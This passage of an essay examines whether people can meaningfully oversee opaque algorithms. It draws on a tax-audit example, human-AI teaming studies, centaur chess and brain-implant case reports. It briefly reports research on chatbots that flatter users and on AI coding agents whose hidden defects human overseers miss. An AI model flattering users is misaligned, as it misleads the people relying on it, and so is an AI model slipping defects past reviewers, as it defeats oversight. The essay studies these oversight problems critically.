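| 28–45 bits per second | 33–54 seconds | 93–149 hours |
| 200 bits per second, if understanding keeps up | 7.5 seconds | 21 hours |

A hundred officers working eight hours each have 800 hours in total, so they could already read every explanation in a day. At the slowest speed in the table, they would have a little over two minutes left for each return. With the hypothetical implant, they would have more than four and a half. The extra time would help, but they still could not ask the café owner about the $15,000 mismatch, hear about the festival and check with the stallholder. The office would need 1,250 officers to give each return an hour, and cutting the reading time from 150 seconds to 7.5 would reduce that number by only about 50.

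Text may also be a poor way to present the reasons. *Leverage Laws (2026)*, which analyses how people and AI agents exchange information, argues that a good diagram can convey orders of magnitude more bits per second than prose. Zheng and Meister would answer that most of the bits that reach the eye never affect a decision. But a diagram can still help by letting the visual system do some of the comparing. A better screen could show the officer two bars, one for the café's declared sales of $60,000 and one for card receipts of $75,000, which would make the mismatch clear almost at once without any surgery.

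The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that an officer understands information as fast as she receives it. Bits measure how unpredictable a message is, regardless of its meaning. A string of about 320 random letters contains 1,500 bits, as much as the 300-word explanation, but tells the officer nothing about the café. Jiang points out that a few words can call up a large body of knowledge that two people already share. "Looks like last year's festival" might be enough for an officer who handled a similar case, while a new recruit would need the full 300 words and perhaps a conversation with a colleague.

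Suppose, finally, that no faithful short explanation exists and the officer tries to learn the system's 4,000 factors directly. If each pair of factors can interact and each interaction takes 10 bits to describe, she has to take in about 80 million bits. That would take 93 days without a break at 10 bits per second, but less than 5 days at 200. She would have to do this only once for each version of the system, so the faster connection would make a real difference. But she would then have to apply nearly 8 million remembered relationships to every return. If the implant applied them for her, she would receive only the result, which she already has as a score.

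## Controlled experiments: what people gain and lose when paired with algorithms

In a non-integrative partnership, a tax officer who cannot keep millions of relationships between factors in her head could work beside a program that applies them for her, and the taxpayer could have a program of her own. This arrangement needs no surgery, so researchers have tested versions of it on thousands of volunteers, and chess players tried it in public for years.

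### A private assistant for the taxpayer

Danaher had three reasons to doubt that personal algorithms would keep people involved in public decisions. Large organisations hold the data, most people would have to use an assistant that somebody else built, and people who work with such an assistant seem to do better when they defer to it.

The café owner's case shows how much an assistant's help depends on the data it has. His assistant can read the audit letter, his return and the tax code. It would probably suggest comparing his declared sales with his card company's figures, which would lead him to the $15,000 from the street festival. It can help him understand his own affairs and write a good reply. But it can only guess whether the mismatch or the repair bill pushed his score up to 91, because only the tax office has the other cafés' returns and the system's past scores.

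Another drawback of relying on an assistant that somebody else built is that chatbots tend to agree with their users. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' actions more often than human judges did, and users trusted these chatbots more than those that flattered them less. A taxpayer with a weak case might therefore prefer an assistant that told her she was right.

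Danaher's point about deference has more evidence behind it than his others. He took it from Tyler Cowen's account of chess teams, and chess has changed considerably since then.

### What became of the chess teams

In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults engines (chess-playing programs) during the game (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*). "Freestyle" events then let teams combine several people and several engines, and players called these teams "centaurs". The largest freestyle events were eight online tournaments held between 2005 and 2008.

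The human partner still contributed to the play in those years. *What are humans still good for?* (2013), Cowen's post on Marginal Revolution, lists some of the ways: telling an engine to stop wasting time on an obvious move, preparing a trap for an opponent's program, and noticing where two engines recommended different moves and making both search deeper. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives an example from Edwards's own games. Engines of the time recommended castling in one position because it left White a pawn ahead, but Edwards saw that the opponent could block the resulting endgame and draw. He moved a rook instead, reached an endgame that the engines had not searched far enough ahead to evaluate, and won.

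How much better the teams were than engines alone depends on the measure. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, used a later engine to grade 850 freestyle performances and almost as many by computers playing alone in the same period. Two equally good groups would each take about half of the top places. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 when he ranked performances by how often they matched the later engine's preferred move, but slightly fewer than half when he ranked them by average error size.

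By 2013 some players thought that people could no longer improve on the engine in a 90-minute game, although they still could with a day for each move. Danaher's 2016 statement that human-computer teams played the best chess may already have been out of date except for slow games. In Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), Cowen wrote that engines had for years been too strong for a human partner to help, and that a program had now taken over the job of choosing between engines. The program combines up to ten AI systems and plays better than AlphaZero, one of the strongest of them, does alone.

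Human players continued to make a difference longest in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move and may use engines. Edwards won its 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins followed an opponent's clerical error. The next final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025, and ten of its 17 players shared the title. According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), 126 of its 136 games were draws, and the other ten were wins only because one player, a former world champion, died.

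So many draws show that no finalist contributed enough to beat another. The human players may still have contributed something, since every player had an engine and good play by both sides may simply lead to a draw. Ciancarini and Pareschi's explanation is that a person who overrules a much stronger engine is much more likely to spoil its move than to improve it. They also describe research on tournaments in which ordinary chess skill predicted results less well once strong engines joined, and skill in choosing and configuring engines began to matter.

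A stronger partner can still have weaknesses. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) built simulated teams from Maia, a program that imitates human players, and Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. He found that such teams could in principle do much better than either member. In practice, it is hard to know when to follow the weaker one.

Chess also differs from government in its purpose. A player who copies an engine's moves wins the same points whether or not she understands them, but an officer who copied an algorithm's audit recommendations without understanding them would fail at the part of her job that interests Danaher.

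### Does the person add anything?

Two comparisons are easy to confuse when researchers study people and AI together. *Augmentation* is the difference between the pair's performance and that of the person alone. *Synergy* is the difference between the pair's performance and that of whichever member does better alone. If *P* stands for performance, *H* for the human and *A* for the AI:

augmentation = *P*(*H* + *A*) − *P*(*H*)

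synergy = *P*(*H* + *A*) − the larger of *P*(*H*) and *P*(*A*)

Suppose an officer judges 70 of every 100 returns correctly, the algorithm 85, and the two together 80. The augmentation is +10 because the officer does better with the algorithm than alone, and the synergy is −5 because the pair does worse than the algorithm alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), a gain the paper calls augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone. This second comparison, called synergy, averaged −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07.

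The average combines gains and losses. Pairs outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two (synergy of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. If they are right, an officer would add least to the systems that most outperform her, which are often the ones she finds hardest to understand.

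Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The pattern held even with better AI, with augmentation at 0.53 and synergy at −0.35. The synergy figure rests on much less data, because only 171 of the results included the AI working alone.

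In the newer studies, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This comparison is exploratory, because studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. A tax office could divide the work by having the system compare card receipts with declared sales while the officer finds out why they differ, for example by asking the stallholder about the festival, which the system could not do.

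### Catching the algorithm's mistakes

Public bodies usually justify human review by saying that people will catch the machine's errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, and more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered areas such as general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception.

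They first combined answers that people and the model had given separately, using whichever seemed more likely to be right based on its stated confidence. Then, for the questions on which the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both tests, and in two experiments on earlier AI that Vaccaro and colleagues describe.

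| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Mixed questions, separate answers combined | 49.9 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Mixed questions the AI found hard, people shown its two best answers | 28.4 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

In the last row, assisted people slightly outperformed the model on questions that were hard for it, but their improvement came mainly from adopting the model's answers when those answers were right. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues made people more accurate without making them noticeably better at catching errors.

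People had few chances to correct the model, because it was wrong and they were right on only 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence did little to identify those questions, since it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. The participants were not specialists, and an experienced tax officer judging returns might do better.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and whether someone would be rearrested. When the AI correctly contradicted a person's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. This is almost the reverse of the simple obedience to computers that Danaher feared and that the results above could suggest.

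This stubbornness made people less accurate, because the AI was right more often than they were. In 100 typical cases, the AI contradicted people correctly in 21 and wrongly in 13. At the rates that Berger and colleagues report, people ended up right in about 18 of those 34 cases, but they would have been right in 21 if they had always deferred to the AI. Danaher's point about chess therefore applies here too. If accuracy is all that matters, people would often do better to defer, though they do not always do so.

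Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that avoids this choice. A person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. By the same rough arithmetic, it gets about 21 of the 34 disputed cases right, as many as always following the AI would, but it lets two people who agree with each other overrule the algorithm.

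A tax office would have to change its routine to use this procedure. An officer who receives only flagged returns already knows how the system classified them, so the office would need to mix in unflagged returns without telling her which were which. It would also need more staff, because between 22% and 49% of cases in the experiments required a tiebreaker. At those rates, 10,000 returns would require 2,200 to 4,900 second opinions. The procedure also wouldn't give the café owner an explanation, since two officers and an algorithm can agree for different reasons.

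Catching errors may be harder still when an AI does a long task by itself. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw AI agents writing code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They detected many more defects in some tasks than in others, yet felt about equally confident across tasks. A supervisor could not have told whose oversight worked from the number of checks each person made or how confident they felt.

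Over time, people may also get worse at checking. Mitchell and colleagues revive Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who get repeated permission requests from an AI agent stop paying attention to what they approve. Theirs is a position paper and some of its evidence is self-reported, so it is better support for the existence of the danger than for its size. But an officer who clears a hundred flags a day would have many chances to develop the same habit.

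### Better answers without better understanding

In the 2024 analysis, adding an explanation to the AI's advice made no significant difference to the pair's performance. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, though this comparison too was exploratory. Berger and colleagues found that explained advice was less accurate than the tiebreaker procedure in 11 of the 16 experimental conditions in which people saw explanations, and that expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice.

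All of these results measure whether people gave the right answer, and a rise in accuracy is poor evidence that people understood the AI. Suppose 77% of a system's flags are correct, the same rate as the AI in Berger and colleagues' data. A fluent paragraph under each flag might persuade officers to accept more flags. Their accuracy would rise even if the paragraphs had nothing to do with how the system reached its scores.

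An experimenter could test whether officers understand the explanation by having them use it. For example, the experimenter could remove the $15,000 mismatch from the return and ask officers whether the score would fall, or insert a false reason and see who objected. An officer who passed could tell the café owner which facts mattered. The meta-analyses cannot show whether people understood explanations, because they collected results on task performance.

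Xu and colleagues also tried breaking questions into smaller parts. The model answered the parts where its confidence was high, and people answered the rest. Accuracy on questions about long passages rose by 25 percentage points, but deception detection did not improve. They suspect this was because the parts concerned what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. Dividing an audit into separate checks of receipts, deductions and dates could similarly leave nobody checking whether they all made sense together.

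In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people who checked an AI's work what they needed. They gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted to understand how the AI made its decisions, to have clear responsibilities, and to make a contribution that mattered.

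Faas and colleagues draw on a theory by Sterz and colleagues, in which an effective overseer needs four things. The first two are the power to intervene and enough knowledge to see when she should, which roughly match participation and comprehension. She also needs control over her own state, such as not being exhausted, and the motivation to do the job properly. An officer with five minutes per return could have the power to intervene but lack the other three.

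### Brain signals in group decisions

One set of experiments comes closer to the integrative partnership because it connects people's brains to the decision. Researchers at the University of Essex recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp and used it to estimate how likely each person's answer was to be correct. In *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* (Poli, Valeriani and Cinel, 2014), volunteers did the simple task of judging whether two patterns matched. The same researchers moved on to searches of more realistic scenes in *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (2017).

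In *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments*, Valeriani and Poli (2019) then added an algorithm. Ten volunteers memorised a face and looked at 288 pictures of crowded indoor scenes for 0.3 seconds each. After each picture, they clicked to say whether the person was in it. A face-recognition network judged the same pictures. The researchers also trained a separate program for each volunteer to distinguish brain activity around correct clicks from brain activity around incorrect ones, and tested it on pictures not used in training.

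The group's decision was a weighted vote. Each member's answer *d* counted as −1 for "present" and +1 for "absent", and a weight *w* expressed the estimated confidence in it:

group answer = the sign of (*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₐ*d*ₐ), where *a* is the algorithm

Suppose two people answer "present" with weights of 0.9 and 0.8, while a third person and the algorithm answer "absent" with weights of 0.5 and 0.6. An unweighted vote would be a tie. With weights, "present" gets 1.7 and "absent" gets 1.1, so the group answers "present".

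The volunteers were right 72.3% of the time on average and the network 84.4%. Someone who always clicked "absent" would have scored 75%, because the face was missing from three-quarters of the pictures. The volunteers found the face in 56.9% of the pictures that contained it, and the network in only 41.7%. But the network rarely raised a false alarm, and the volunteers raised more. Combining the two could therefore use the strengths of both.

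In an article for The Conversation, Valeriani explains that groups of people without the network were less accurate than the network alone, whatever the group's size. Groups of at least five people plus the network were more accurate than either. Valeriani and Poli report a largest improvement of 35%, which must be a relative gain, since adding 35 percentage points to the volunteers' average would take it above 100%. This is an example of synergy, although the evidence comes from only ten people. The researchers combined them into groups afterwards by computer, and the members never met or discussed a picture.

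*Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021) tested ten volunteers on two military-style tasks, with no algorithm casting a vote. The volunteers watched dark video scenes and decided whether a figure was wearing a helmet or a cap. Weighting their votes by brain activity, response time and their own confidence ratings gave better group decisions than a simple majority in groups of two to eight. In most comparisons, these weights also gave better decisions than weights that left out brain activity.

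### Is a brain signal a contribution?

Each volunteer in the face experiment clicked an answer, and that click could change the group's decision. The volunteers' brain signals determined how much weight each click received, but none of them saw their own weight or could dispute it. Valeriani and Poli also asked the volunteers how confident they were, but left those ratings out of the vote because the brain signals predicted correct answers better.

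That is sensible for finding a face, which is either there or not, but it would be more troubling in a tax office. Suppose five officers vote on whether to audit the café, and only one remembers the street festival. She votes against the audit but hesitates because she has never contradicted her colleagues before. A decoder could treat her hesitation as a sign of error and give her vote less weight. A simple majority vote would also have gone against her, but it would have counted her vote in full, and in a discussion she could have told the others about the festival.

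Her vote passes the test of participation but her brain signal does not, because she made no judgement about how much weight her vote should get. Somebody else's program uses the signal as evidence about her. If the system showed her the reading and let her reconsider before voting, the signal might help her take part, because she could treat it as a warning that she was unsure.

A more direct connection between brain and machine does not necessarily help either. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that earlier systems tried to read people's decisions from their brains. Groups using those systems did better than single people who pressed keys, but much worse than equally large groups who pressed keys and took a majority vote. The decoders misread people's intentions, which almost never happens when people press a key.

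### Teaching people what an opaque system has learned

A person can also learn from an algorithm and then decide without it. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment of this kind, published by Schut and colleagues in 2025. It used AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero developed its own ideas about the game, and no one can read them directly from the numbers inside its network.

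The researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that corresponded to chess concepts. They kept the concepts that were missing from a collection of human play and seemed possible to teach. They then tested four elite grandmasters before and after showing them positions that illustrated these concepts, and the grandmasters performed better afterwards.

This experiment is the most encouraging for anyone who hopes to make opaque systems comprehensible, because people learned something from inside the system and could use it without an implant or an assistant at the board. It also avoids Danaher's objection that a calculator's user gets a result without understanding how the machine produced it. A tax office might similarly discover that its network responds to an unfamiliar pattern of payments, and teach officers to recognise it.

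The result calls for caution because four people is a very small sample, and elite grandmasters are among those most able to learn a new chess idea. The researchers also discarded concepts that seemed unteachable, so we can infer little from the result about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could ever absorb. And a grandmaster can choose better moves without being able to give a reason for them, but an officer has to tell the café owner what was wrong with his return.

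If only the best officers could learn such patterns, everyone else would have to trust those officers, which is the rule by experts that Danaher wanted to avoid. Teaching would serve his purpose better if it produced reasons that an ordinary taxpayer could check.

Other researchers, including some at the AI company Anthropic, study the inner workings of AI models, partly to build tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. For the tax officer, such a tool might turn a score of 91 into "card receipts exceed declared sales". That sentence would be very useful if it were accurate, but she would probably not notice if it were wrong, since a mistaken translation can read as smoothly as a correct one. Ciancarini and Pareschi separate three questions about any explanation of a chess move: whether the system can produce one, whether it is correct about the position, and whether it matches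 what led to the move. An explanation of an audit could likewise describe a real mismatch in the café's accounts that had no effect on the score.

Some of this is easier to check in chess, because an analyst can play out the moves in an explanation. A tax office could at least remove the mismatch from a copy of the return and see whether the score fell. The officer could do this without understanding the network, and the café owner's representative could ask for the result.

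### From the laboratory to the tax office

In nearly all of these experiments, somebody knew the right answer, such as whether a picture contained the face. A tax office can check the returns it audits, but it seldom learns which of the returns it cleared were false, so it could not calculate synergy in the same way. Its officers would also work with the system for years, whereas the face experiment took about 25 minutes. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 figures do not show how working with AI affects learning or skill in the long run.

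The volunteers also had little at stake and were free to leave. Those in the face experiment earned £16, plus up to £4 for correct answers. Someone who has received an audit letter may be frightened, may not have kept her receipts, and may doubt that the office will listen. An assistant could affect her quite differently from a paid volunteer, and the size of an average effect in a laboratory cannot predict how.

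Most importantly, the participants in these studies were making decisions, and hardly any were affected by them. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that the phrase "human in the loop" rarely refers to the people a decision affects. They argue that it often describes someone whose presence has no evident effect on the outcome. They want researchers to watch officials at work and find out how often those officials overrule a system.

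A study of citizens would have to start with the letter they receive. Researchers could randomly assign assistants to half of a group of taxpayers facing audits and compare the two halves' outcomes. They would need the tax office's records to check whether the replies addressed the factors that had raised the scores, and an independent auditor to judge which replies deserved to succeed. They could then count how often a good reply changed the decision, since a taxpayer who understood the flag perfectly with her assistant's help might still lose if the officer had only five minutes to read her reply and accepted the score.

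## Trials and case reports: people who live with brain implants

Volunteers in the face-recognition experiment took part for about 25 minutes, whereas people with brain implants live with an algorithm for months or years. Some depend on it to speak, work or avoid injury. Their situation comes closest to a real integrative partnership. However, accounts of their lives often conflate regaining a lost action with feeling like the author of that action and understanding the algorithm that helps produce it. A person can regain an action without feeling like its author, and can do both without understanding the algorithm.

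### From an attempt to speak to words on a screen

Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away the ability to move and speak. In 2023 surgeons placed four small grids of electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, explain how the system turns his attempts to speak into words:

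1. Harrell tries to say something. His muscles no longer produce clear speech, but the attempt still produces activity in his brain, which 256 electrodes record.
2. Every 20 milliseconds, software reduces the recording to 512 numbers, two for each electrode. One counts how often nearby neurons fired and the other measures the power of the signal.
3. A neural network converts these numbers into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English, plus silence.
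4. Language models find the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. When Harrell finishes a sentence, a large language model re-ranks the candidates.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a computer can read them aloud in an imitation of the voice he had before his illness.
6. Harrell can correct the text by looking at buttons or moving a cursor, and he rates how accurate it was.
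7. The software uses sentences from that day to keep adjusting the network, because brain signals drift over time.

The third and fourth steps are opaque to Harrell, who can't tell why a burst of activity made one sound more likely than another. Errors can also be hard for a listener to notice, because the language models are more likely to produce common English sentences, and a wrong sentence can be fluent. A listener might have suspected an error in "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which Harrell marked as only mostly correct. But "we were to understand or figure out in that moment", which he marked as incorrect, could easily have come from a real conversation.

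Harrell can catch such errors because he knows what he was trying to say and can compare it with the words on the screen. He doesn't need to know how the network produced them. A tax officer who reads a risk score of 91 has no comparable knowledge to check it against. Harrell's success with an opaque decoder is therefore weak evidence that people could supervise opaque systems whose correct output they don't already know.

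His case is very strong evidence of restored action. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 words per minute, compared with fewer than seven with his earlier methods. He rated 53% of the sentences as correct straight away, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly correct. The remaining 8% or so were wrong. The newest decoder got more than 99% of the words right in tests with sentences researchers had chosen, but Card and colleagues say that it was not consistently as accurate in conversation.

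Harrell describes life with the implant in Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, a post he wrote partly through the device. Before he had it, he needed an assistant and a nearly silent room to convey a fraction of what he wanted to express. "Now I am part of the conversation," he writes. He reads to his daughter, helps with her problems at school and works as a consultant. He finds his routine with the device "a little boring" to explain and takes this as a good sign.

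A device that has become boring is nearly transparent in use, but Harrell's still needs some attention. His wife has to clean the skin around the connectors on his head and plug him in each day, and he would like a portable, wireless system that turns brain activity directly into a voice. Using the network every day also hasn't shown him how it works.

He also had a reason to accept surgery that most people lack. "When you have ALS, you have a different calculation of risk," he writes. He was about to lose his livelihood and nearly all contact with other people. A healthy officer who can already speak and type would take the same surgical risk for a much smaller benefit.

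### When an action feels like one's own

Harrell writes as though the words are plainly his. Researchers call this feeling the sense of agency and have tried to measure it. Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, studied a man with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) who had used an implant for two years. Electrodes in his motor cortex recorded his attempts to move his right hand. A computer decoded each attempt and stimulated his forearm muscles so that the hand moved.

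On each trial, the researchers asked him to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb. When the computer had decoded the attempt correctly, the system performed the intended movement half of the time and the opposite movement the other half. He saw the movement on a virtual arm, felt it through his muscles, or both. He then said whether he had felt in control and how confident he was. Over 844 trials, the answers followed the feedback closely:

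| What the man saw or felt | Trials in which he felt in control |
|---|---|
| Saw the intended movement | 93.8% |
| Saw the opposite movement | 5.2% |
| Felt the intended movement | 97.5% |
| Felt the opposite movement | 8.8% |
| Saw and felt the intended movement | 100% |
| Felt the intended movement but saw the opposite | 68.9% |
| Saw the intended movement but felt the opposite | 52.2% |
| Saw and felt the opposite movement | 7.6% |

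The man seldom felt in control of a movement that was wrong in every way he could perceive. His sense of agency was much less reliable when his senses disagreed. If the virtual arm moved correctly while his own muscles did the opposite, he still felt in control about half the time. Someone who designs what a user sees can therefore influence how responsible the user feels for what a machine does. An office that showed its staff a reassuring message after each automated audit might affect them similarly, although nobody has tested this with implants.

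Serino and colleagues also found that activity in the man's motor cortex differed between trials depending on whether he felt in control. Most of this difference came from the feedback. Once they had removed its influence statistically, brain activity predicted at most about 3% of the variation in his ratings. A later study, *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, reanalysed his data and tested healthy people with scalp electrodes. It suggests that the feeling of control depends partly on brain activity before the movement begins.

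Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, found that people generally felt less control when the result differed from what the computer had decoded, but they distinguish this from cases in which the difference corrected a badly controlled action. The distinction matters for any system that helps its user, because help also makes the result differ from the raw brain signal. A user might readily accept a correction as her own action if it took her where she wanted to go.

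Users can also feel responsible for too much. *Consent in flux*, a paper on informed consent, describes interviews that Kögel and colleagues held with nine people who had used brain-computer interfaces. Nicole said the robotic arm "became my arm" on about the second day of training, and she began to say that she, rather than the arm, had moved. Another participant blamed her own lack of concentration when the system produced a wrong command, saying "I got cross with myself." The decoder may have been at fault, but she couldn't see inside it and assumed the fault was hers.

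This mistake would be harmless in most of daily life, but in a tax office it could hide a software defect, since officers who blamed themselves for bad flags would be slow to report it. Together, the interviews and Serino's experiment suggest that researchers can use a person's sense of agency to judge whether an action matches what the person wanted and perceived, but can learn very little from it about whether the person understands what the algorithm did.

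### Sharing control with a copilot

In Serino's experiment, the computer was supposed to carry out the man's command. Some newer systems add an AI that works out what the user probably wants and helps them do it. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, built such a "copilot" for people who control a cursor or a robotic arm with brain signals. Their device is wearable, so users need no surgery (UCLA Samueli, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025). The same approach could work with implants, whose signals are usually clearer.

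With the copilot, a participant with paralysis reached targets with the cursor at 3.9 times the previous rate, according to the study's abstract, which Special Education Today quotes. The participant also used the robotic arm to move blocks, which was impossible without the copilot. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) calls this an initial study. These figures, too, come from a single person.

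Success rates don't show how much of the action was the participant's. If there are four blocks on a table and a copilot always guides the arm to the nearest one, a user who usually wants the nearest block will succeed most of the time, but the arm would reach the same block even if she weren't paying attention. If the copilot instead waits for some sign of which block she wants and then steadies the arm, the choice is hers even though the machine does most of the steering. Both systems could have the same success rate.

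An experimenter could test whether the copilot follows the user or its own prediction by asking her to pick an unlikely block, or to change her mind halfway, and counting how often the arm followed her. This would be a small version of the test of participation. A good copilot would follow her even when it had predicted a different choice.

*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes systems in which a brain signal only triggers an automatic sequence. Such systems can outperform direct control because brain signals are noisy, but users in earlier research preferred more control. Chess players who overruled their engines faced a similar choice between better performance and a part in the game.

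Giving up control of the details need not matter much when someone is reaching for a cup. Healthy people don't consciously direct each muscle in their arms either, and a user who chooses the cup and can stop the arm has made the important decision. The goal is harder to separate from the details in an audit. If an officer chose only the goal of finding tax evaders and a copilot chose which facts to consider, the officer would have left most of the judgement to the copilot.

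### Advice about one's own brain

A few people have received advice from an algorithm through an implant. NeuroVista, a company in Seattle, developed one that warned people with epilepsy when a seizure was likely, and surgeons in Australia placed it in 15 patients. Sixteen electrodes on the surface of the brain sent signals to a unit in the chest, which passed them to a device the patient carried. Computers in a laboratory then looked for patterns that came before each patient's seizures, and researchers adjusted the algorithm to that patient's brain. After that, the device used a red light and a beep to warn the patient to take medicine or find somewhere safe.

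For *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the 15, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Four said the device gave them more control or confidence. One of them, who took up activities such as cricket, said, "I could push on and do what I wanted to do." A fifth ignored the signals and "just kept on doing my own thing". The remaining patient became depressed. She said the device was "always beeping and always red" and made her feel that she had no control.

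The patient who relied on the device most said that it felt "like an alien at first" but gradually became part of her: "it was me, it became me". Her words closely match those of Rita Leggett in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a New Yorker article reproduced on downes.ca. "We were calibrated together," Leggett said of her device. "We became one." She had lived with epilepsy since birth. She once broke her jaw badly when she fell during a seizure, and she felt mortified in front of anyone who had seen her have one. When the device first warned her, she was at the hairdresser and had time to go home and get into bed. From then on she took medicine whenever the warning light came on, and she stopped having seizures.

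Leggett passed the test of participation in one sense, because the device advised her and she decided what to do. Gilbert, O'Brien and Cook (2018) say in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation* that the device kept patients "in the decisional loop". They add in a note that devices of this generation could, in theory, release a drug automatically. A patient might reasonably prefer that, since she would consent to it and the drug would affect only her own body. An official who automated a decision about someone else's money could not justify it in the same way.

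Her comprehension was more limited. She knew that a red light meant a likely seizure, but not which features of her brain activity had triggered it. Taking the medicine also made the warnings harder to check, because if no seizure followed, she could not tell whether the medicine had prevented one or the warning had been false. She had good practical reasons to trust the device, but they came from how her life had improved, not from seeing how the algorithm reached its warnings.

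Trust of this kind can go too far. She told the interviewers that with the device she felt she could do anything and that "nothing could stop me". Gilbert and colleagues think this may be a sign that she had a distorted view of her abilities, though they warn that they cannot tell from interviews alone how accurate such feelings are. Gilbert (2015) had already asked, in *A Threat to Autonomy?*, whether implants that predict events and give advice might threaten their users' independence. Danaher discussed that paper for the IEET, asking whether such implants would free people from unwanted brain activity or become a way of controlling their minds.

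Hannah Galvin, another participant in the trial, hated her device almost at once. According to the New Yorker article, it was working properly and predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, far more than she or her doctors had known about. Before the operation, she had treated her seizures as short interruptions and hadn't wanted to know more about them. Now a light kept alerting her to them, and she felt as if someone else were inside her head. She became depressed and was relieved when surgeons removed the implant.

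Her case counts against the assumption that people will welcome an accurate algorithm. She received correct information that she could not use, because nobody can take medicine a hundred times a day. A tax officer whose implant signalled every small irregularity in every return might also have more information than she could act on, and she could not take the implant off at the end of the day.

### When the company took the device back

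NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, and the patients had to give up their implants. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers and offered to remortgage their house, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted by jmason.ie (2024). She was the last person in the trial to lose the implant, very much against her will according to the article. The New Yorker article gives a milder account, in which the team let her keep the implant for as long as possible, and removal was inevitable because nobody would have been there to help if the battery failed or the wound became infected.

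The two accounts are consistent about how much she lost. She wept when a reporter asked about the device six years later. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) interviewed one patient from the trial over six years. They report that she felt more able to act with the implant and suffered lasting harm after its removal, which they believe is the first reported case of this kind. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review of research on removing implants, mentions other patients who felt confused or detached from themselves afterwards.

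The implant therefore made Leggett dependent on a company as well as on an algorithm. A tax officer whose understanding came from an implant could lose her part in decisions if the supplier went bankrupt or the office cancelled the contract. An outside assistant can also be lost, but removing it doesn't require surgery.

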